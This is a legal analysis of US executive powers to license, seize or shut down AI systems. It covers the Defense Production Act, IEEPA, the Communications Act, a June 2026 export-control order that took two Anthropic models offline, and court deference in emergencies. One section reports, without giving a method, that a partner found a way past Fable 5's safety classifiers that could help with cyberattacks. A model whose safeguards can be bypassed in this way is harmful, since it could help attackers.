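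Lower courts must follow the parts of Roberts's opinion that six justices joined, which hold that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. That holding matters little for AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the remaining opinions are not binding precedent, so a trial judge does not have to accept Roberts's statements that the major questions doctrine covers emergency statutes in general or applies to foreign affairs. The judge must still follow earlier majority decisions, including *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the student loan case, in which the Court applied the doctrine to an emergency law despite a similar argument for flexibility.

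The justices' votes in *Learning Resources* may be a better guide to an AI case than the holding. Six of the nine (Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett and the three dissenters) accept the major questions doctrine for domestic matters. Only three voted to apply it to foreign affairs, and according to Kavanaugh even Gorsuch would set it aside where the president has constitutional powers of his own. Government lawyers would therefore have good reason to present an AI order as a response to foreign spies or hackers, while a company challenging the order would want to present it as regulation of an American industry.

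### The Defense Production Act

The DPA is the most obvious statute for a government that wants to act against AI companies at home, because it requires neither a foreign threat nor a declared emergency. Three of its original seven titles survive. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities". Title III pays for new production. Title VII includes a power to demand information, in section 705. Congress let the other four titles lapse, including Title II, the requisition power that Truman had found too slow.

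The surviving powers are in force as of 5 December 2026 but may soon lapse. The 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but recent ones have been much shorter. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September. Trump signed a stopgap law in early September that extended the government's defence production powers, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gave the new expiry date as 11 December. Lawmakers had not settled on a successor to the stopgap when they returned from their Thanksgiving break on 30 November, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

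Two episodes have tested how far the Defense Production Act (DPA) applies to AI, though neither produced a court ruling. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on section 705 of the Act. Critics objected that the DPA was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* called both objections "legally dubious". It described the order as unusual, however, because the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry's capacity, while the order required AI companies to report indefinitely. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

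The second episode involved Title I. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA if Anthropic did not drop its limits on military use of Claude by that Friday. Rozenshtein, in an analysis excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, called this an enormous escalation from Biden's reporting rule. He argued that the legal question depended on what the Pentagon was demanding. It might want the existing model without the contract terms that barred certain uses, or it might want Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards.

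The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms and that a retrained Claude was a product it did not supply. The Pentagon could have replied that the model was the same whatever the contract said. That is a fair response on the usage limits, but a poor one on retraining, which would change the model. The Pentagon instead labelled the company a supply chain risk.

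Biden's order makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But all three test measures would use the Act to stop or take over something, whereas Biden and Hegseth sought information and a product respectively.

The government's best argument for a licensing ban would start from the power to allocate under Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Officials could direct scarce AI chips to companies that met safety conditions and deny them to the rest, which would amount to a licence. Title I lets the president act as he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and Congress has widened the definition of national defence several times. The majority opinion in *Learning Resources* gives this argument some support. It distinguished a 1976 decision allowing fees on oil imports, partly because the oil statute let the president take whatever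 action "he deems necessary". IEEPA lacks that phrase, but the DPA has similar wording.

The objections are stronger. Before using the Defense Production Act to control the civilian market in a material, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the normal market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). These conditions suit a military supply shortage but fit badly when the aim is to keep chips from anyone who might build something dangerous. No president has used this allocation power since the end of the Cold War. In practice the Act mostly stimulates production. In October 2026, for example, the Energy Department was drawing on it for a gas pipeline and power lines (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy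 projects*, 2026). A court applying *West Virginia v. EPA* would probably see a nationwide AI licensing system as a major power that Congress had not clearly authorised. The Institute for Law & AI set out to list every plausible power and concluded that existing law could not support full oversight of this kind.

A compute seizure has somewhat better prospects if the government needs the computers. It could place priority orders for most of a data centre's capacity, which the owner would have to fill first. That would give the government the use of the machines without formal control. An order meant to leave them idle would be much harder to justify, because a priority order is a contract for something the government wants. A 1948 law, still in the U.S. Code, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. It is another of the statutes Truman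 chose not to use. The law covers articles and materials, which may not include computing time.

The Act gives little support for a shutdown order. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could order a company that lacks the required safety approvals to prioritise other work. A judge would want to know the purpose of that work, because if officials had invented it to keep the company busy, the order would look like a ban without statutory authority.

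Congress may soon narrow Title I. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service had found no matching Senate bill as of August.

One DPA power would avoid most of these problems because it depends on the companies' consent. Section 708 lets companies make agreements if the president approves, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying those agreements out. The Institute for Law & AI notes that AI laboratories could use it to agree on a pause in large training runs. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war* reported that Trump invoked the same kind of agreement for munitions makers in June 2026.

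### IEEPA

Presidents have used IEEPA in most of the emergencies they have declared since the 1970s, and its verbs suit an AI shutdown better than they suited tariffs. An order forbidding foreigners to use an American model "prohibits" a transaction, so it resembles the other 98 actions on Kagan's list. Biden's 2023 order also used IEEPA, as the basis for a rule requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers. It relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. The Institute for Law & AI found that this part of the order was much less controversial than the part that used the DPA.

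The government would have difficulty showing the foreign link that the law requires. The threat must come at least substantially from outside the country, and the order must concern property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has "any interest". A model that an American company trains in Texas, on its own chips and for American customers, meets neither condition on its face. The government could argue that hostile states pose a foreign threat by trying to steal the model, and that the company's foreign shareholders have an interest in it. Anthropic's investors, for example, include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. Even a judge who rejected the major questions doctrine would have reason to hesitate over the shareholder argument. Most large American companies have some foreign shareholders, so accepting it would turn a law about foreign dealings into one about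 nearly all business.

IEEPA is therefore a poor basis for a general licensing ban, though it could support restrictions on foreign companies that rent American computing power for training. The president could also use it to freeze chips or data centres that belong to a hostile foreign owner. A freeze stops the owner from using or selling the property but does not transfer it to the government. IEEPA lets the president confiscate property only from foreigners whom he links to an armed attack or hostilities against the United States.

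Of the three cases, a shutdown order limited to foreign users has the strongest basis in IEEPA, although in practice it may also cut off American users, as happened in June 2026. The company could still invoke the Berman Amendment, which denies the president any power under IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. Its examples include films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. Congress passed the amendment in 1988, after officials had seized books and magazines from countries under embargo, and strengthened it in 1994.

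In 2020 two federal trial judges relied on the amendment to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The government said it was regulating the company's business dealings, not its videos. The judges answered that cutting off those dealings would stop Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad, and that the amendment also forbids indirect controls. An AI company would make the same argument about the text and images its model sends to foreign users.

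The government would have two replies. First, the Treasury has long read the amendment as protecting only material that exists at the time of the transaction, and a model writes its answers on request. Second, the amendment has an exception for certain export controls aimed at weapons proliferation or terrorism, which might cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. No court decision about AI supports either reply. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to classify than its answers, because people cannot read them and they serve mainly to run a machine. The Institute for Law & AI considers their status unsettled.

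### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the only one of these statutes that expressly lets the president shut down or take control of private equipment. He must first proclaim a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The power covers radio stations and any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added devices in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers might navigate by American signals.

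Computer chips emit radiation in that range. The government could also argue that a data centre with wireless links can help guide a drone, or that an AI system can plot a course, and could point to the law's words "any device". On that reading, section 606(c) would authorise both a compute seizure and a shutdown order during a declared emergency, but it would also cover most phones and laptops in the country.

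That breadth is likely to defeat the argument under either approach to interpretation in *Learning Resources*. For Roberts, the argument would find an enormous power in a little-used provision. Kagan would probably read the words about navigation, in context, as describing equipment that sends out a signal others can steer by, and a rack of AI chips sends out no such signal. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it unclear whether courts would apply the section to AI, and calls such a use "completely unprecedented". The section gives even less support to a licensing ban, because it concerns existing equipment and not what people may develop with that equipment.

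The table gives the likely legal position under each statute if a company challenged the measure. No court has decided any of these points for AI.

| Statute | Licensing ban | Compute seizure | Shutdown order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Unlikely; reporting duties are much safer | Priority use of computing time is plausible; no power to requisition | Unlikely |
| IEEPA | Unlikely for US companies; plausible for foreign customers | Can freeze foreign-owned chips, but not ordinary US-owned ones | Plausible for foreign users, subject to the Berman Amendment |
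| Section 606(c) | No real basis | The powers fit, but AI chips probably fall outside them | Same difficulty as for a seizure |

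## The June 2026 order that shut down two Anthropic models

When the US government cut off access to a frontier model, it used export control law rather than any of those three statutes. Export controls are usually meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals. No judge ruled on the order, but it is still the best available test of how far an existing law can stretch to cover a shutdown, partly because Bloomberg published the letter and lawyers could compare its wording with the statute.

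### A voluntary framework, then a letter

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. According to R Street, Trump had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders objected that it would slow them down in competition with China.

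Section 3(c) of Trump's order says that section 3 is not intended to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. R Street read this as a bar on mandatory licensing, and accused the Commerce Department of imposing the regime Trump had just ruled out. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every agency's existing powers. Section 5 also says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not win a lawsuit by citing the disclaimer, though it could use it to embarrass the government.

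Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, one week into the 60 days, when there was no finished framework to follow. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

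Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, the letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

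Formally, the order imposed a licence requirement that did not restrict American users. But Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest early account of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. He said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks thought the flaw could help make a cyber weapon work, and he presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

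Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre.

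Anthropic disputed both the danger and the process in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same night. The company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet make a model immune to such bypasses.

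Anthropic later acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. It said that every other model it tested, including several less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

That does not contradict Kessler, because strong safeguards can still have a gap that worries officials. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a harder problem for the government. If a hacker could get the same help elsewhere, removing Fable made nobody much safer, unless officials had reason to think the bypass would unlock more of the underlying model's abilities. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and no public version of the government's evaluation is known.

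### The way back

Technical staff from both sides met at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick, while Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of government-approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under restriction, so Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

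The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Much of this resembles the voluntary framework of 2 June, but Anthropic agreed to it while its newest product was off the market.

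### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent legal basis for US controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that Kessler runs, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls an item by listing it publicly or by restricting particular uses and buyers.

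An is-informed letter is quicker because it takes effect at once, with no public consultation. It is a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The government has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, typically for sales to specific buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler told the House committee that such a letter does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. The government can therefore impose a licence requirement more easily than a company can get a licence.

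Lutnick cited two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, and neither fits the order well.

One was section 744.22 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The section defines military-intelligence use narrowly, covering such things as developing, operating or repairing weapons and other listed military items in support of a military intelligence service. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so it would normally refuse the licence that Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for.

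The section does not mention Canada or France, yet the order covered nationals of both. The government's best answer is that people can easily fake their location online. An order naming only Russia would have stopped few determined Russians, and R Street, a critic of the order, made the same point about location checks. That might justify a broad rule for anonymous customers, but it does not explain the ban on Anthropic's foreign engineers, since the company knew who they were. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking ability gave the fear of military intelligence use some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

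The other provision was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 Act. It requires the commerce secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and lists "informing a person that a license is required" as one way to do so. This seems clearly to authorize an is-informed letter, but the power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which describes a process involving several departments and a period for public comment. No such process for Fable or Mythos is publicly known, and Kessler said that the order had no interagency review because none was required.

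The government could reply that the section allows "interim" controls, which would be of little use if officials had to finish a slow public process first. That is a sensible argument about the section's purpose, but the text applies interim controls to technology that officials have already identified.

Section 4817 also lets a developer invoke the Berman Amendment, IEEPA's protection for informational materials, against an export control. Under this section, the secretary "may not control" technology described in the part of IEEPA that contains the amendment. A developer that could show its model was informational material would have the sort of explicit prohibition that ultra vires review requires. The government could then rely instead on section 744.22, which has no matching exception.

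### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions apply only if someone exports something. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export to include an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also includes a "deemed export", which means releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats a deemed export as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco therefore counts as exporting it to China, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident or has certain protected status.

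An AI company could be exporting a model's weights, its outputs, or remote access to it, and the government's case is different for each.

**Weights** are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration put some model weights on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule and stopped enforcing it, although part of the text was still in the published regulations in August 2026. But Fable's users never receive the weights, which stay on the servers that run the model. As Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work on the model, possibly including the researchers best placed to fix the flaw.

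The statute defines technology to include information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might be technology, and sending it abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein raised this theory, which has the advantage that the user plainly receives the answer.

The argument that the models' answers could help someone make a controlled item would support a much narrower order than Lutnick's. Nearly everything people ask a chatbot for, such as a contract summary or a recipe, has nothing to do with controlled items. Harvard Law Review also objects that the letter named the models rather than their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. To justify banning all access because some answers are dangerous, the government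 would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous requests from the rest, which would reopen the factual dispute about the bypass.

**Remote access.** This is the theory the government needed, because the order applied to all use of the models by foreigners, whatever they asked.

Its main obstacle is the definition of "release". Under the regulations, a foreign person's inspection of an item counts as a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code. When BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Someone who types a question into Fable sees the reply but not the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives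 no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely rely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

The government will probably respond by citing distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the replies. If enough access lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, then giving access is arguably a slow way of handing over the model. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories use distillation.

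The Harvard Law Review essay answers this point with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. A skilled engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's reply one.

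The analogy works well for foreign users inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because the object code exception appears only in the deemed export rule, and sending a program overseas can still be an export. A better argument for users abroad is that the program has not been sent to them. Distillation takes many queries, so the risk of it would more easily justify limits on bulk use than a ban on a Canadian developer with one account.

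The government's theory that using Fable amounts to receiving its technology may also put Fable outside the regulations, which do not cover software that the owner has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Under that theory, Anthropic arguably published the technology on 9 June, when it opened the model to general use. The government could answer that accounts and terms of use are restrictions, and the argument would not apply to Mythos 5, which was never public.

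In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer from the bill that existing law does not already cover such use. A judge would probably treat the bill as modest support for that reading, because the House alone does not speak for Congress and legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about a power that may already exist. The bill was still pending when the government withdrew its order.

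### How strong the government's case was

Rozenshtein found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order, while an essay in the Harvard Law Review questioned whether the law supported it. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Rozenshtein also thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, which is the weak point the Harvard essay concentrated on. He argued that export control law can cover some aspects of an AI model and allows a letter of this kind. But he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which provisions Lutnick had cited. The Harvard essay was written with the letter's text available.

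A judge would have had to decide whether a whole model counts as technology, whether sending a reply counts as exporting it, and whether a rule about named countries could support a worldwide order. If the government relied on section 4817, the judge would also have had to decide whether officials must identify a technology through the public process before controlling it. These are mostly questions about what the law means, so a court could answer them without judging for itself how dangerous Fable was.

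The government could not have counted on much deference to its new reading on remote access. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court observed that it had rarely deferred to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation when that interpretation conflicted with an earlier one. But with APA review barred, a court might have upheld even a strained reading. The argument about the missing identification process would have had a somewhat better chance, because the plaintiff could point to specific words in the statute.

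Four House members, two from each party, put several of the same questions to Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process, what facts supported a finding about military intelligence, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They requested answers by 26 June, and Lutnick eased the restrictions that day.

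No court reached any of these questions, because Anthropic negotiated and Legion dropped its suit.

### The power since June

BIS could avoid some of these problems next time by acting openly. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a temporary control with technical thresholds. Every developer would then at least know which model abilities worry the government, though the control would not settle whether remote access is an export.

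As of early December 2026, no later is-informed letter against an AI model is known, but the letters are private and a company that received one might not announce it. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks government measures, lists the June order as revoked. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic made a successor, Fable 5.1, generally available on 1 September.

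The government still claims the power. In the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether officials could compel the next laboratory to come forward under a voluntary framework. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer stays outside the framework, and that companies now know this.

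## How far courts accept the government's word that there is an emergency

Howard Lutnick did not have to declare an emergency before sending his letter in June 2026, because officials can use export control law at any time. A president who froze AI chips under IEEPA, or took over equipment under section 606(c), would have to declare one, and the affected company would probably argue that no emergency existed.

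A company challenging an emergency measure could make any of three arguments. It could deny that anything out of the ordinary was happening. It could accept the facts but deny that they matched the words Congress used, such as "unusual and extraordinary threat". Or it could accept that there was an emergency but argue that the measure did not fit it. Judges almost never entertain the claim that there is no emergency at all. They usually decide for themselves what a statute's words mean. Their practice on whether a measure fits the danger has changed several times since 1905.

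### Whether there is an emergency

Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, ignored a call-up during the War of 1812, and a court martial punished him. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the power to decide whether an invasion threatened "belongs exclusively to the President", and that his decision bound everyone else. The Court reasoned that a militia would be little use if each soldier could dispute the danger before reporting for duty.

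Glass (2025) surveyed recent cases in *Partisan Emergencies* and found that courts still mostly avoid deciding whether an emergency exists. The clearest example is *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* (2020), in which environmental groups and others argued that there was no emergency at the southern border. The trial judge called this "a quintessential political question" and dismissed the claim. He reasoned that the National Emergencies Act doesn't tell courts how dire a situation must be to count as an emergency, and that any standard he invented would be a policy choice.

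That is one trial judge's view and does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court has never interpreted "national emergency" in the Act. In a parallel suit by sixteen states, a California judge considered whether the wall met a budget law's requirement of an "unforeseen" military need, without ruling on the declaration itself. He thought the states had a strong argument that it did not meet the requirement, but he refused them an injunction for other reasons.

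A company that directly challenged the declaration of an AI emergency would therefore probably lose. This is especially likely if the president cited foreign hackers, because the judge in the border case gave weight to the link with national security. The company would do better to argue, as the states did, about the wording of the specific power. Canadian judges have been more willing to ask whether a declared emergency was real in their rulings on the Emergencies Act.

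### Whether the facts meet the statute's words

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". In March 2025 President Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was carrying out such an invasion, partly at the direction of Venezuela's government. Three Venezuelans held in Texas challenged the proclamation.

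In 2025, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted all the president's findings about what had happened, including who was directing the gang. But it decided for itself whether those events amounted to an invasion or a predatory incursion, and held that they did not. The judges added that a president cannot simply proclaim an invasion but must say what is happening, so that a court can compare it with the law.

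An AI company would welcome this approach. A judge could accept that foreign spies were trying to steal a model and still ask whether the threat came "in whole or substantial part" from outside the country, as IEEPA requires. The government would have to do more than assert that a model endangered national security.

But the full court agreed to rehear the case and vacated the panel's decision. In August 2026 Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, dismissed the appeal as moot because the government had deported all three men under ordinary immigration law. Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but would otherwise have ruled for the president because, in his view, judges must defer when a president declares an invasion.

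Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks the government deliberately made the case moot. After losing before the panel, it sought a rehearing instead of appealing to the Supreme Court, which suggests it expected to lose there too. He says nobody appears to have been deported under the Act since 15 March 2025, but no binding decision stops a later president from trying the same theory. The withdrawal of the June order left AI law in a similar position.

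In October 2025 Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois National Guard, over the governor's objection, to protect immigration officers in Chicago. He relied on a law that applies when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Two lower courts rejected his claim that the protests amounted to a rebellion or the danger of one (GBH, 2025). The appeals court found too little evidence for the deployment even under a deferential standard.

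The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) also went against him, because of how the majority read the term "regular forces". The majority thought it probably meant the army, while the government had read it as civilian officers. On the majority's reading, the president would first have to be in one of the rare situations where the law allows soldiers to enforce it, and be unable to enforce it even with them. The ruling was interim, and the majority expressly left open whether courts can review a president's findings under this "or any other statute". Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, said the president would have "great discretion" in making the finding. Justice Alito, dissenting with Justice Thomas, saw no basis for rejecting the president's view that civilian officers could not cope.

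On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that the earlier deployment of 4,000 National Guard members in Los Angeles was unlawful. The same three judges had let the deployment continue in June 2025, applying a "great level of deference", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). This time the majority rejected the argument that courts could not review the president's decision, and found that his claim of a "rebellion" fell outside a "range of honest judgment", as quoted in Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*. The dissenting judge thought the court should not have ruled at all, since the government had wanted to drop its appeal.

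"Range of honest judgment" is a useful phrase for an AI case because it describes a standard between accepting the president's claim outright and having the judge decide the question afresh. Under this standard, the president may be wrong, as long as an honest person could see the facts as he does. The law professor Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, called the decision important for judicial review of emergency powers. The decision binds only courts in the western states, including the federal court in San Francisco, where Anthropic has already sued once.

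A president who loses under one statute can try another. Just Security noted that after the Illinois decision, Trump could still invoke the Insurrection Act or claim inherent constitutional power, though the Court's reasoning created new obstacles to both. A president whose AI order failed under IEEPA could likewise turn to export controls.

The Supreme Court may soon say more about how far a proclamation binds judges. It has agreed to hear a challenge to Trump's use of a declared "invasion" to bar people from seeking asylum, according to the ACLU's *Supreme Court to Hear Challenge to Trump Proclamation Eliminating Asylum*. The ACLU represents the challengers, who won in both lower courts.

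### Whether the measure fits the danger

In 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's board of health ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him $5. The Supreme Court upheld the fine in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), saying judges should step in only if a measure had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly invaded rights. Governments have relied on this lenient test ever since, often to defend much harsher measures.

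The Court deferred less to the executive in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), whose facts are closer to a dispute over AI. The governor of Texas declared an insurrection in several counties where oil producers were breaking state limits on output, and sent in troops to enforce the limits. The Court accepted his decision that he needed soldiers to keep order, but upheld an injunction against his limits on the producers who had sued, because no military necessity justified them. A president who declared an AI emergency and then capped how much computing power companies could use would face the same kind of objection.

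The Court asked far less of the government during the Second World War. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), it unanimously upheld a curfew on people of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast, accepting that the army had no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), it voted six to three to uphold an order expelling them from their homes. The government defended the expulsion with a report by General John DeWitt, who commanded the region. Glass recounts that the justices asked at the hearing how they could second-guess the general about military necessity.

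The government knew that parts of the report were false. DeWitt had claimed that people on the coast were signalling to enemy ships by radio, but the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated and found no evidence of it. Government lawyers argued fiercely over whether to tell the Court, and the solicitor general then defended the report in sweeping terms.

Researchers found the records in the early 1980s. They showed that even the claim that there was too little time to investigate loyalty was untrue. DeWitt originally wrote in his report that lack of time was not the problem, because he believed that no amount of investigation could establish loyalty. The War Department had him change it. A federal judge vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction in November 1983, and Gordon Hirabayashi had both of his vacated by 1988. Glass notes that Justice William Douglas later regretted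 voting with the majority in *Korematsu* and blamed the Court for following the Pentagon "so literally".

The Court has since repudiated *Korematsu*, but it still defers to the government on security. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned Americans who wanted to teach a Kurdish armed group to settle disputes peacefully under international law. A statute made it a crime to give listed terrorist groups any training. The government argued that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and lends it legitimacy. Because the law restricted speech, the Court applied a demanding standard, but the government still won. The majority said that in national security cases officials need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before judges give weight to their conclusions.

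Government lawyers defending an AI order would probably cite *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the travel ban case, first. Immigration law lets the president bar foreigners whenever he "finds" that their entry would harm the country's interests. Trump's proclamation described a worldwide review of how well other governments vetted their travellers. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this description more than met the requirement for a finding, and that the policy needed only a plausible connection to security. The government never disclosed the underlying report. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, compared the decision with *Korematsu*. Chief Justice Roberts answered that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and had nothing to do with the case.

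A company could distinguish *Hawaii* fairly easily. That case concerned foreigners outside the country, over whose entry the president has unusually wide powers, and a statute that left almost everything to his judgment. A licensing ban would regulate American companies at home, under statutes that set more conditions.

The Supreme Court's approach changed sharply within six months during the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020 a California church objected to a rule limiting worship to 25% of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, the Court voted five to four not to suspend the rule. Chief Justice Roberts, citing *Jacobson*, wrote that such decisions belonged to elected officials and that an "unelected federal judiciary" should not second-guess them.

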